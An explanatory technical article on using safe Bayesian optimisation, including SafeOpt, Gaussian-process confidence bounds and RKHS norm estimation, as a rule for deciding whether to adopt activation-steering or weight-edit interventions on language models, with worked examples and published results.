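# Safe Bayesian optimisation as a rule for accepting steering interventions on language models

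## What a steering intervention is and why choosing one needs a test

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. After training, developers often want to change the model's behaviour slightly, for example so that it refuses fewer harmless requests or flatters its users less. Steering is one family of methods for doing this. A steering intervention alters the model's internal state while it runs, or edits its weights directly, to shift one chosen behaviour. It needs little data and computing, but it often changes other behaviours unintentionally.

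Safe Bayesian optimisation is a method for tuning a system by trial and error when some settings are too damaging to try even once. Its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, tries a setting only if a cautious estimate of the result stays above a safety threshold. No published work appears to have applied SafeOpt to steering, and it is an open question whether comparing a cautious estimate with a threshold would be a good rule for deciding when to steer a model.

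### Adding a vector to the residual stream

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as the token's embedding. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because each layer passes on its results by addition, an engineer can add another vector between two layers. The later layers will process it along with everything else, and it persists unless one of them removes it.

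A common recipe for the vector is the difference of means. The engineer collects a set of prompts or responses that show the wanted behaviour and another set that lack it or show its opposite, runs the model on both, and records the numbers in the residual stream (the activations) at one layer. The steering vector v is the average activation over the first set minus the average over the other. As *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) sets out, the model then runs as usual except that at the chosen layer each activation h becomes

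h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength. At α = 0 nothing changes, and a negative α pushes the other way. The recipe assumes that a concept such as "safe code" corresponds roughly to a direction in activation space. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, treat that assumption as approximate, and good enough for steering where it holds locally.

The formula doesn't specify how to build v, which layer to add it to, or at which token positions. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, build v from 500 generated responses for the concept and 500 for contrast. The contrasting set can hold either the opposite of the concept or unrelated text, and these give different vectors. Other researchers take v from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a dictionary of recurring features. *From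 Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers at layer 40, which leaves half the network to act on the change, and adds the vector at every token position. One can also steer only the prompt, or only its last token.

The strength α has no natural unit. Activations get larger with depth and differ in size between model families, so the same α can have a negligible effect at one layer and overwhelm the model at another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses strength as a fraction of the activation's length, and sweeps it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A *setting*, written x, is a full specification of direction, layer, strength and token positions.

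Weight changes follow similar arithmetic. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tune a model on a task, subtract the old weights from the new ones to get a "task vector" τ, and set the weights to θ + λτ, where λ plays the role of α. The two kinds of intervention are closely related, because adding a constant vector to a layer's output is the same as changing that layer's bias, the constant it already adds, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works*. The difference that matters for a decision is that an operator can switch an activation edit off, or change its strength, from one request to the next, whereas a weight edit affects every answer until someone reverses it.

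### Gain and side effects

The *unsteered model* is the model as it stands, with no intervention. Every judgement about steering is a comparison with it. Given some score for the model's answers, the *gain* of a setting is

d(x) = (expected score of the model steered at x) − (expected score of the unsteered model)

with both expectations over the same inputs. The unsteered model's own gain is exactly zero, by definition, and nobody has to measure it. A *side effect* is a change in any behaviour other than the target. Side effects arise, on Ostermann and colleagues' account, because models often store several concepts in overlapping directions, so that a push along one moves others as well.

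In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) set out to reproduce with open tools a 2024 demonstration by the AI company Anthropic, in which a steered model kept bringing conversations round to the Golden Gate Bridge. Louapre took a sparse-autoencoder feature for the Eiffel Tower, added it at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and tested a range of strengths α on 50 prompts. A second language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it mentioned the tower, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. Below α = 5, the steered model behaved almost exactly like the unsteered one. Between 5 and 10, the score for mentioning the tower rose while the other two fell, rather abruptly. Above 10, all three scores collapsed and the output turned into strings like "E E E E".

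The best strength in the sweep was 8.5. Louapre then evaluated it again on 400 prompts, with longer answers:

| | Concept | Instruction following | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 0 | about 2 | just under 2 |
| α = 8.5, 50 prompts | about 0.75 | about 1.5 | about 1.0 |
| α = 8.5, 400 prompts | 1.03 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

Whether that is a gain depends on how the three grades are combined into a score. Their plain average is about 1.3 for the unsteered model and 1.05 for the steered one, so d(x) is roughly −0.3 and not steering is best. Louapre noticed this and used the harmonic mean instead, which is zero whenever any grade is zero. On that measure the unsteered model scores 0 and the steered model 0.44, so the gain is positive. Neither choice is wrong, but someone has to make it before the trials begin, because it can determine whether steering counts as a gain. An average can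 also hide differences between prompts. In informal tests, a strength of 11 produced gibberish in reply to "Who are you?" and a clear mention of the tower in reply to a request for business ideas.

Other steering interventions show the same trade-off. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steers a model towards seven types of question and finds that greater strength improves the match with the target, but the score for fluency and format falls at high strengths. Xu and colleagues compared steering vectors with two kinds of weight update on two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. In every case, preference for the target concept grew about linearly at small strengths and then levelled off, while the ability to give a coherent, relevant answer peaked near zero strength and declined on either side.

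Taimeskhanov and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect some loss. They prove that, in a simplified transformer, steering with a small α raises cross-entropy (the standard measure of error in predicting the next token) in proportion to α². The proof assumes a perfectly trained model, whose error is already at its minimum, so any small change raises it. Real models are not perfectly trained, but cross-entropy followed the same U-shape across the language models they tested on a million tokens of web text. Gentle steering may therefore do little damage relative to its benefit, since the damage grows quadratically at first, while Xu and colleagues saw the benefit grow linearly at first. But a threshold that allowed no rise in cross-entropy would reject nearly every intervention of this kind.

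### The decision

Someone who wants to steer a model has many possible settings, can try only a limited number of them, and can always leave the model alone. Each trial means generating and grading many answers. Louapre's scheme calls the judging model three times per answer, or 150 times for one setting on 50 prompts. Trying a coarse grid of settings does not always help. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) finds that some concepts can be steered at almost any reasonable layer and strength, while others can be steered only within a narrow range that a grid can easily miss.

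The results are also noisy. The same setting gives different text on each run, prompts differ in difficulty, and a grade of 0, 1 or 2 is coarse. Louapre calculates that with 400 prompts for each model, a difference between two averages must be at least about 14% of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. With 50 prompts for each model, the same formula gives 39%. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would remove some of this noise, but not the part from sampling and grading.

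Searching makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer tries a vector at ten strengths in each of 32 layers, and none of the 320 settings has any real effect. At the usual 5% significance level, about eight of them will look significantly better than the unsteered model by chance. A developer who picks the setting with the top score will then report an improvement that a repeat measurement would probably not confirm.

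A real improvement can also come with a loss that the score doesn't measure. Ilharco and colleagues tried several ways of making GPT-2 Large, an older language model, less toxic. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at predicting toxic text, cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to zero. This was the lowest figure of any method they compared, so anyone counting only toxic outputs would have chosen it. But it also raised perplexity on ordinary text (another measure of prediction error) from 16.4 to more than ten billion, which made the model useless. Subtracting a task vector left 0.8% of outputs toxic and raised perplexity only to 16.9.

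Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of trials a search needs. A probability model, usually a Gaussian process, uses all the trials so far to estimate a score and a standard deviation for every setting, including untried ones. A formula then picks the setting most worth measuring next, either because its estimated score is high or because little is known about it. The developer runs that trial, refits the model with the result, and repeats the process until the budget runs out. Louapre used this method to tune up to eight features at once, for which a grid would have been far too large.

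In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, a bad trial only uses up part of the budget. The safe version tries a setting only if the probability model predicts with enough confidence that it will be safe. This restriction may matter little in laboratory tests, where incoherent output harms nobody, but it matters much more if the trials run on real users. The same check can also help decide, at the end of the search, whether to adopt the setting it found.

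### The rule

Write μ(x) for the estimated gain at a setting and σ(x) for the standard deviation of that estimate. The lower confidence bound is μ(x) − βσ(x), where the multiple β sets how cautious the estimate is. The rule is then:

adopt x only if μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ t; otherwise keep the unsteered model

With t = 0, an intervention passes only if it looks better than doing nothing even on a pessimistic reading of the evidence. If β = 2, an intervention with an estimated gain of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10 has a bound of 0.10 and passes. One with an estimated gain of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25 has a bound of −0.05 and fails, even though it may well be the better of the two. More trials would shrink its standard deviation and might let it pass.

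The developer therefore has to justify the intervention but not the unsteered model, which seems right when the unsteered model is already in use and people know its faults. As a result, a developer with a small budget will reject some good interventions.

For side effects, a threshold of zero is usually too strict, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues' result shows. The natural change is to set t = −ε, where the tolerance ε is the largest loss against the unsteered model that the developer will accept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a similar rule for choosing α, which is to maximise the presence of the concept while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a fixed limit. Their rule makes no allowance for noise, and the confidence bound would add one. Scoring the target and the side effects separately, each with its own threshold, also avoids a problem with Louapre's averages, where whether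 steering beat the unsteered model depended on the formula used to combine the grades.

The rule compares an intervention only with doing nothing, so an intervention can pass it and still be a poor choice. When Louapre used the system prompt to tell the unsteered model to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer, the harmonic mean was 1.67, compared with 0.44 for steering.

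## How a Gaussian process turns a few trials into a lower confidence bound

A Gaussian process (GP) gives the rule its estimated gain μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). It treats the gain as a random function and assumes that the gains at any finite list of settings follow a joint normal distribution. The result of each trial updates that distribution through linear algebra.

The developer first chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between the gains at x and x′ before any trial. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

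k(x, x′) = a² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The number a is the standard deviation of the gain at any one setting before the trials start, so it reflects how large the developer expects gains to be. The length scale ℓ controls how far from the tested setting a trial's result still helps predict the gain. Two gains have a correlation of 0.61 if their settings are one length scale apart, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. Other kernels, such as those in the Matérn family, allow rougher functions.

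Suppose the developer has run t trials and measured gains y₁, …, y_t, each equal to the true gain plus independent noise with standard deviation s. If the expected gain before any trial is zero everywhere, then

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

The column y holds the measured gains, K is the t × t matrix of covariances between the tried settings, k(x) is the column of covariances between x and each tried setting, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The term s²I keeps the mean from passing through every noisy point, and a larger s means a single trial moves the mean less far from zero. The variance is its value before any trial minus the reduction due to the trials.

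The second formula does not include the measurements y. The standard deviation σ(x) depends on where the trials were and on the chosen kernel and noise level, so it is as small for very inconsistent results as for consistent ones. Only refitting a, ℓ and s to the data can correct this, and developers often refit them as the search goes on.

### A worked example

Take an invented case in which the direction and layer are fixed and only the strength varies. The score runs from 0 to 100, with a = 10, ℓ = 1, s = 2 and β = 2. The known gain of zero at strength 0 enters the calculation as a free measurement without noise. Fixing it leaves the covariance

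c(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k(x, 0) k(0, x′) / k(0, 0)

At strength 0.5 the remaining variance is 100 × (1 − e^(−0.25)) = 22.1, so the standard deviation has dropped from 10 to 4.7 before the first trial.

Now the developer tries strength 0.5 and measures a gain of +4. The noise variance is 4, so the new mean is 22.1 / (22.1 + 4) × 4 = 3.39. The new variance is 22.1 − 22.1² / 26.1, which also happens to be 3.39, and its square root is 1.84. The lower bound is therefore 3.39 − 2 × 1.84 = −0.29, so this setting fails with a threshold of zero.

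The same trial also changes the estimate at strength 1, which has not been tried. Before the trial, the gain there had a variance of 63.2 and a covariance of 34.7 with the gain at 0.5. Its mean becomes 34.7 / 26.1 × 4 = 5.3, which is higher than the mean at 0.5. This is because the curve starts at zero and has risen by the time strength reaches 0.5, and a smooth curve will probably keep rising for a while. But the standard deviation is still 4.1, so the lower bound is −2.9.

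A second trial at 0.5 that also gives +4 has the effect of one trial with half the noise variance:

| Mean, then lower bound | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0, −9.4 | 0, −15.9 | 0, −19.8 |
| One trial of +4 at 0.5 | 3.4, −0.3 | 5.3, −2.9 | 3.1, −15.0 |
| Two trials of +4 at 0.5 | 3.7, +1.0 | 5.8, −1.5 | 3.4, −14.6 |

After two trials, strength 0.5 passes. Strength 1 looks better on average but still fails, because its lower bound is below zero. Raising that bound above zero would take twelve trials at strength 0.5 averaging +4. Strength 2 is too far from 0.5 for these trials to change its bound much.

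These figures depend heavily on the length scale ℓ, which is the developer's assumption about how quickly gains vary with strength. With the same model and measurement, reducing ℓ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the bound at strength 1 after the first trial from −2.9 to −12.0.

### Why the bound must hold everywhere at once

With β = 2, a normal distribution has about 2.3% of its probability below the lower bound. That figure applies to a single setting that the developer picked in advance. A search relies on many bounds and uses them to choose settings, so it tends to find places where the estimate is too optimistic, just as picking the best of 320 useless settings produces a false success.

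Time adds to this. The developer recalculates the bounds after each trial and uses them to decide where to go next and when to stop, so a bound that is wrong only briefly, at the fourth trial, can still send the fifth somewhere harmful. A safe search therefore needs a guarantee of the form

P( |d(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ β_t σ_t(x) for all settings x and all trials t ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the total failure probability that the developer will accept.

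The 2.3% is also an average over functions drawn from the Gaussian process, whereas a developer is working with one model, which has one gain function. For that function, a bound with β = 2 might almost always hold or almost always fail. The guarantee above applies to a fixed gain function, and its probability comes only from the noise in the trials.

### A valid beta

Most analyses of SafeOpt use a multiplier that Chowdhury and Gopalan proved valid in 2017. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give it as

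β_t = B + R √( 2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

The noise must be sub-Gaussian with parameter R, which means roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The maximum information gain γ_{t−1} is the most that t − 1 trials could reveal about the function, calculated as the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/s²) over all choices of t − 1 settings. Spreading trials out increases the expression more than repeating one setting, which adds little.

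B is an upper limit on the gain function's norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space consists of weighted sums of kernel bumps, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of such a sum is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Steep changes make the norm large, and the kernel determines what counts as steep. With the kernel of the worked example, a single bump 10 points high has a norm of 1. A gain that starts at zero and reaches 4 points by strength 0.5 has a norm of at least 0.85. If it reaches 4 points by strength 0.1, the norm is at least 4.0.

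The first term of β allows for error between the tried settings, where μ(x) can miss the true gain by up to Bσ(x) even with noiseless measurements. The second term allows for noise that happens to push several measurements in the same direction.

The maximum information gain is awkward to calculate and makes the bound wider than it needs to be. Fiedler and colleagues recommend a version that they derive from a 2013 doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori, which uses the settings actually tried. In the notation used here it is

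β_t = B + (R/s) √( ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

The developer can compute all of this once they have a value for B. The determinant is slow to compute for large t, but this kind of search rarely runs more than a few dozen trials.

In the worked example, with B = 1, R = 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives β = 3.9 after two trials. The lower bound at strength 0.5 is then −1.6 instead of +1.0, and the developer would need five trials averaging +4 to raise it above zero. With B = 10, the developer would need about 45 trials with the same average. The number of trials needed for a guarantee therefore depends mostly on B, which the developer has to supply before the search.

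### What happens when beta is wrong

Fiedler and colleagues report that every SafeOpt implementation they knew of avoided the problem by fixing β at a constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. To test whether this matters, they generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with an RKHS norm of exactly 10 under a squared-exponential kernel. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and checked whether the band μ ± 2σ contained the whole function.

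Averaged over the functions, the band failed in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, which is close to the largest value possible with that average (about 4,450), so the band must have failed nearly always for some functions and hardly ever for others. A developer who has only one function therefore can't rely much on the average. The size of the average also calls for some caution. The published paper places the functions on the interval from 0 to 1, but the preprint describes drawing all the measurements from that interval and checking the band from −2 to 2. If the preprint is right, many of the failures may have occurred where there were no data.

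A confidence band can fail somewhere without causing an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt itself. They set the safety threshold a little below each function's average value and gave the algorithm a slightly cautious limit on the function's slope. On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 searches with β = 2 tried at least one unsafe setting. With the computable β, the correct norm of 10 and δ = 0.01, none did. When the norm in the same formula was set to 2.5, 1,338 did, compared with a nominal limit of about 100.

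That function was the worst of the 100 for both of the flawed settings. The results for the whole set were milder:

| Multiplier | Unsafe searches, average | Unsafe searches, worst function | Searches that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Computed, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Computed, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
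| Computed, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance is the share of the possible improvement over the safety threshold that the search achieved. β = 2 is therefore a passable rule of thumb, since on average it kept about 96% of searches safe and found better settings than the valid formula did. But a developer can't tell in advance which functions it will fail on. Fiedler and colleagues add that a developer can't tune β until the failures stop, because each failure does damage in the situations SafeOpt is meant for.

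The last two rows show why choosing a very large B doesn't solve the problem. SafeOpt starts from a few settings that the developer vouches for. A large B widens every band, most of all at untried settings, where σ is largest. If no new setting clears the threshold, the search can only repeat its starting settings, which eventually stops helping. In the worked example, endless trials averaging +4 at strength 0.5 would bring the mean at strength 1 to 6.3 and its standard deviation down to 2.95, but no lower, because every trial would be at the same strength. With any fixed β above about 2.1, strength 1 would never pass. The search would have to reach it through intermediate strengths, and with a large enough B, even the nearest one on the developer's grid fails.

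A wrong length scale can lead to unsafe trials, just as a wrong norm can. When Fiedler and colleagues gave the Gaussian process a length scale four times too long, unsafe trials reappeared in roughly one search in ten, even though they kept B at 10. A function's norm depends on the kernel, so a function with a norm of 10 under the right kernel can have a much larger norm under a kernel suited to smoother functions. Using the wrong kernel family with the right length scale made little difference.

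Their own remedy takes the Gaussian process out of the safety check. If the gain can change by at most L per unit of distance between settings (its Lipschitz constant) and the noise never exceeds E, then one measurement y at x guarantees a gain of at least y − E − L × distance at every other setting. The Gaussian process is still used to choose which setting to try next, but β can be tuned without affecting safety. This version had no unsafe trials, failed to start in 0.018% of searches and reached 90.90% of the possible improvement. However, the experimenters calculated L from the test function itself, which no real developer could do. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that L is still the better quantity to have to guess, since an engineer can relate a maximum slope to physical knowledge or simulations. That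 argument is weaker for steering strengths, which have no comparable physics.

### Estimating the norm from data

The trials alone cannot in general determine B, because a narrow spike between two tried settings could raise the norm without limit and leave every measurement unchanged. We can calculate the norm of the smoothest function that fits noiseless data, but Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) point out in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that this is only a lower bound on the true norm. (The 0.85 in the worked example is a bound of this kind.) Every method of estimating B therefore has to assume something about what the function does between the trials.

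Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, assume that the unknown function behaves like a random function. Their method first trains a small neural network to predict the norm from the course of a search, using artificial functions with known norms. Then it generates thousands of random functions that agree with the measurements so far, and accepts the prediction only if it exceeds their average norm by a statistical margin. If the prediction keeps failing this check, the method multiplies it by a safety factor. In a demonstration with a true norm of 1, the smallest value that could pass was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The estimate is therefore very cautious early on, when caution restricts exploration the most. The guarantee requires the average norm of the random functions to be at least the true norm. They acknowledge that this can fail, especially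 when the function is very rough and there are few trials, and they do not prove that the full search is safe.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) supply that proof in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. They replace the average with the scenario approach, a technique from control theory that draws many random cases and chooses a limit that nearly all of them fall within. Here the cases are 1,000 random functions that fit the data. The method discards roughly the 80 largest of their norms and sets B to the largest that remains, or to the neural network's prediction if that is higher. It never lowers B later in the search. With the settings in their experiments, the guarantee is that B is large enough with 90% probability, at a 99% confidence level, and the whole search then stays safe with about 89% probability. This is much weaker than the 99% that SafeOpt guarantees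 when the norm is known.

In a test on 200 functions, the method set B too low only twice. In another test, with a true norm of 5, it stayed safe and found the best setting, while SafeOpt with B = 25 ran out of trials before finding it and SafeOpt with B = 1 made unsafe trials. However, the method assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random ones come from the same probability distribution. The paper acknowledges that this amounts to a prior belief about the function, which the fixed-function guarantee was supposed to avoid. The test functions also challenge the assumption only weakly, because they were random sums of kernel bumps, much like the functions that the method compared them with. Stronger evidence for the method is that it also improved simulated robot controllers with up to eight adjustable parameters, and a real pendulum, without an unsafe trial.

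Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm without using random functions. They measure the function on finer and finer grids and compute the norm of the smoothest curve through the points each time. For certain kernels, theory gives the rate at which this norm approaches the true one as the grid spacing h shrinks, so they fit the curve c − c′h^b to the squared norms and use its value at h = 0 to estimate the true squared norm. A second algorithm aims to give an upper bound instead. On functions of one variable with known norms, its estimates were within about 0.6% of the true norms, though one was very slightly too low (4.49873 against 4.49880).

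This accuracy takes far more data than a safe search can collect. The method used up to 513 measurements for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two, all without noise and at settings that were safe to try. It also assumes the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, and it does not cover the squared-exponential kernel. The theory is exact only in the limit of an infinitely fine grid, so on any real grid the estimate is partly a heuristic. The method might help with steering in a laboratory, where a developer can densely sweep one strength parameter, but only if averaging over many answers first makes the noise negligible.

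### Relaxing the noise assumption

A developer must also supply R, the other number in β. The usual formula assumes one value of R for every setting, and it can fail if the noise has heavy tails or grows with the strength of the intervention. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, use the scenario approach to limit the noise in each trial separately. Before each update, they draw artificial noise values from the assumed distribution and take the largest as the limit for that trial. With one function to bound and the settings in their experiments, the first trial needs 71 draws. The noise term in β depends on the square root of the sum of the squared limits, so it tends to grow with the number of trials.

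The method handles any noise that the developer can simulate, so the developer has to know the noise distribution. It still takes the RKHS norm as given. In one demonstration, with heavy-tailed noise that varied from setting to setting, it stayed safe while the standard bounds led to an unsafe trial. The comparison was unfair to the standard bounds, though, because they used R = 0.00001, far below the actual noise over most of the range.

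Steering scores may not need this extra machinery, because grades have a fixed range. A grade between 0 and 2 is sub-Gaussian with R = 1 whatever its distribution. For an average over 50 independently generated and graded answers, R is at most 1/√50, or about 0.14. For the difference between two such averages, one from the steered model and one from the unsteered model, R is at most 0.2. These limits hold at every setting, even if stronger steering makes the answers more erratic. But they require the errors to be independent, which they would not be if a judging model graded a whole batch too generously.

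## How SafeOpt decides what it may try next

Once a developer has lower confidence bounds, the simplest safe search is to try the most promising setting whose lower bound clears the threshold. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) tested that rule in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* and found that it sometimes gets stuck. Because it favours high scores, it can skip a mediocre setting at the edge of the safe region, even when trying that setting would have shown that better ones are safe. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, therefore uses some trials to find the best setting in the known safe region and others to enlarge that region.

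### One round of the search

SafeOpt needs a finite list of settings, a safety threshold h, a Lipschitz constant L, and at least one setting that the developer already knows is safe. For steering, the obvious choice for that setting is the unsteered model. The *safe set* contains the settings that SafeOpt may currently try, and at first it contains only those the developer already knows are safe.

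In each round, SafeOpt computes the confidence interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) at every setting x and keeps only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals for that setting. The lower end, low(x), can therefore only rise and the upper end, high(x), can only fall, so the safe set never shrinks.

Next, SafeOpt looks for new safe settings. A setting x′ joins the safe set if some x already in it satisfies

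low(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

The score at x′ will meet the threshold even if the score at x equals its lower bound and falls at the maximum rate L all the way to x′.

SafeOpt then picks out the safe settings worth trying. A *maximiser* is a safe setting that could still be the best, because high(x) is at least as large as the largest lower bound in the safe set. An *expander* is a safe setting where a good result could enlarge the safe set. To find expanders, SafeOpt repeats the test above with high(x) in place of low(x) and checks whether any setting outside the safe set would pass. It tries whichever maximiser or expander has the widest interval, updates the Gaussian process and starts the next round. When all these intervals are narrower than a chosen accuracy r, the developer can stop and take the setting with the highest lower bound.

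SafeOpt's search can begin slowly, as the earlier worked example shows. The kernel, the noise and β = 2 stay the same. Suppose that strengths come in steps of 0.1, L is 10 points per unit of strength, and the developer accepts a loss of up to 2 points, so h = −2. The unsteered model's known gain of zero certifies strengths 0.1 and 0.2 as safe. The interval runs from −2 to +2 at 0.1 and from −4 to +4 at 0.2. Both settings are maximisers and expanders, and SafeOpt tries 0.2 because its interval is wider.

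Suppose the true gain at strength 0.2 is +1 and every trial measures exactly that. The lower bound there is −2.3 after one trial, −1.6 after two, −1.2 after three and just above −1.0 after four, which is finally high enough to certify strength 0.3. With 50 prompts per trial, the developer has graded 200 steered answers to raise the limit by 0.1. Later steps can be longer, since a setting with a lower bound of +3 certifies everything within 0.5 of it.

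### The best reachable setting

Sui and colleagues assume that the confidence bounds are valid with probability 1 − δ, L is large enough and the starting settings are safe. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt tries meets the threshold, and after enough trials its recommended setting scores within r of the best *reachable* one.

If the developer could learn the score f(x) of every safe setting to within r, they could find the reachable settings by starting with the initial safe set and adding every x′ for which some x in the set satisfies f(x) − r − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h. They would repeat this until no new settings qualified. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm with the same accuracy and L could certify any more settings as safe.

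The number of trials needed to guarantee finding the best reachable setting grows with the number of reachable settings, the maximum information gain and 1/r². The formula is too loose for planning a budget. For the small example in the next paragraph, with r = 1, δ = 0.05 and the multiplier from the original paper, it gives more than a billion trials. If the assumptions hold, a developer can rely on the safety guarantee from the first trial, but the guarantee of finding the best reachable setting applies only in the very long run.

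Now suppose the gain rises in a straight line from 0 to +5 at strength 1, falls to −5 at strength 2, and rises again to +10 at strength 3.5. L is still 10 and h is still −2, but there is no noise. The upper limit of the safe set moves from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.5, 0.9, 1.5 and 1.7. At 1.7 the gain is −2, so SafeOpt can't certify any neighbour from there, and all the strengths between 1.7 and 2.3 are unsafe. SafeOpt therefore never tries strength 3.5, where the gain is +10, and recommends strength 1, where it is +5.

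More trials would not help SafeOpt cross the gap. A certificate based on L covers every setting within some distance of x, so one that reached the far side would also cover the unsafe strengths in between. The developer can get past the gap by declaring a setting on the far side safe at the start. If the layer can vary too, there may also be a safe route around the gap.

It is unclear how often steering produces gaps like this. In Louapre's Eiffel Tower sweep, the output only got worse beyond the best strength, so there was no second peak to miss. Gaps seem more likely between different layers or vectors, where there may be no useful settings between two good ones.

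### Certifying settings without a Lipschitz constant

SafeOpt can also admit a setting without using L, if the Gaussian process's lower bound for that setting clears the threshold. Sui and colleagues mention this option, and *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) adopts it because L is one more number to tune. The search then depends entirely on the kernel and β.

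Researchers used SafeOpt to tune the position controller of a small four-rotor drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The controller had two adjustable numbers, which set how strongly the drone reacted to its distance from the target and to its own speed. SafeOpt could choose from 10,000 combinations of these numbers. In each experiment the drone had to move one metre, and a formula scored its flight over five seconds. The search started from a stable controller that performed poorly. After 30 experiments it had found one that moved the drone quickly and smoothly, and no setting it tried had scored below the safety threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with the setting it knew least about, and that setting makes the drone unstable.

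That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the experimenters deliberately included settings that were certain to cause a crash, which they noted an engineer would normally leave out. They also fixed β at 2, which gives no formal guarantee. Thirty safe trials are encouraging but can't rule out occasional failures. If each trial had a 3% chance of failing, independently of the others, there would still be a 40% chance of no failures in 30.

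### Several constraints

In the drone test, a single score measured both performance and safety. A steering developer will usually want to separate them, for example by maximising the target behaviour while keeping fluency and accuracy above fixed levels. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extends SafeOpt to this case. Each constraint gets its own estimates and threshold, and a setting joins the safe set only if it meets every constraint. Only the objective determines the maximisers. The algorithm then tries the maximiser or expander with the widest interval on any of the scores, and the guarantee covers all the constraints together.

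This changes the two-peak example, because the search can cross the dip between the peaks if the dip affects only the target behaviour and fluency stays acceptable throughout. But a score from 0 to 100 will have much wider intervals than a grade from 0 to 2, so it would dominate the choice of trials. They suggest rescaling the scores to prevent this.

Their version also handles *contexts*, which are conditions that affect the result but that the operator doesn't choose, such as a robot's battery level. A second kernel describes how similar two contexts are, so a trial in one can inform the estimates in another. The method requires at least one safe setting in every context. For steering, a context could be a type of request, and applying no steering would be a safe setting wherever the unsteered model's behaviour is acceptable.

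### Spending fewer trials on the boundary

SafeOpt alternates between expanding the safe set and improving the score. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which does the two in separate stages. It first tries only expanders, then runs an ordinary Bayesian search inside the safe set once the set has stopped growing. On random test functions, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found high scores sooner. Each stage can also use different measurements. A steering developer could map the safe region with cheap automatic fluency checks, and pay human judges to compare answers only afterwards.

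In a test on a patient with tetraplegia, StageOpt chose how a 32-channel electrode stimulated the spinal cord to help the patient grip. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, the algorithm tried no unsafe stimulation pattern. After about 400 iterations, its patterns worked better than the best one the physicians had chosen. However, the algorithm assumes that the patient's responses don't improve over time. If the patient was recovering during those ten weeks, recovery could account for part of the improvement.

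Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, object that SafeOpt and StageOpt map the whole safe region, even when the best setting is well inside it. Their alternative, GoOSE, lets any ordinary optimiser propose a setting and tries it if it is already certified as safe. Otherwise, GoOSE runs trials at safe settings that could help certify the proposed one, and requests another proposal if no safe trial can help. The method in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) instead chooses the trial expected to reveal most about whether some other setting is safe. Either approach would suit steering better than a full map, since every trial requires many graded answers.

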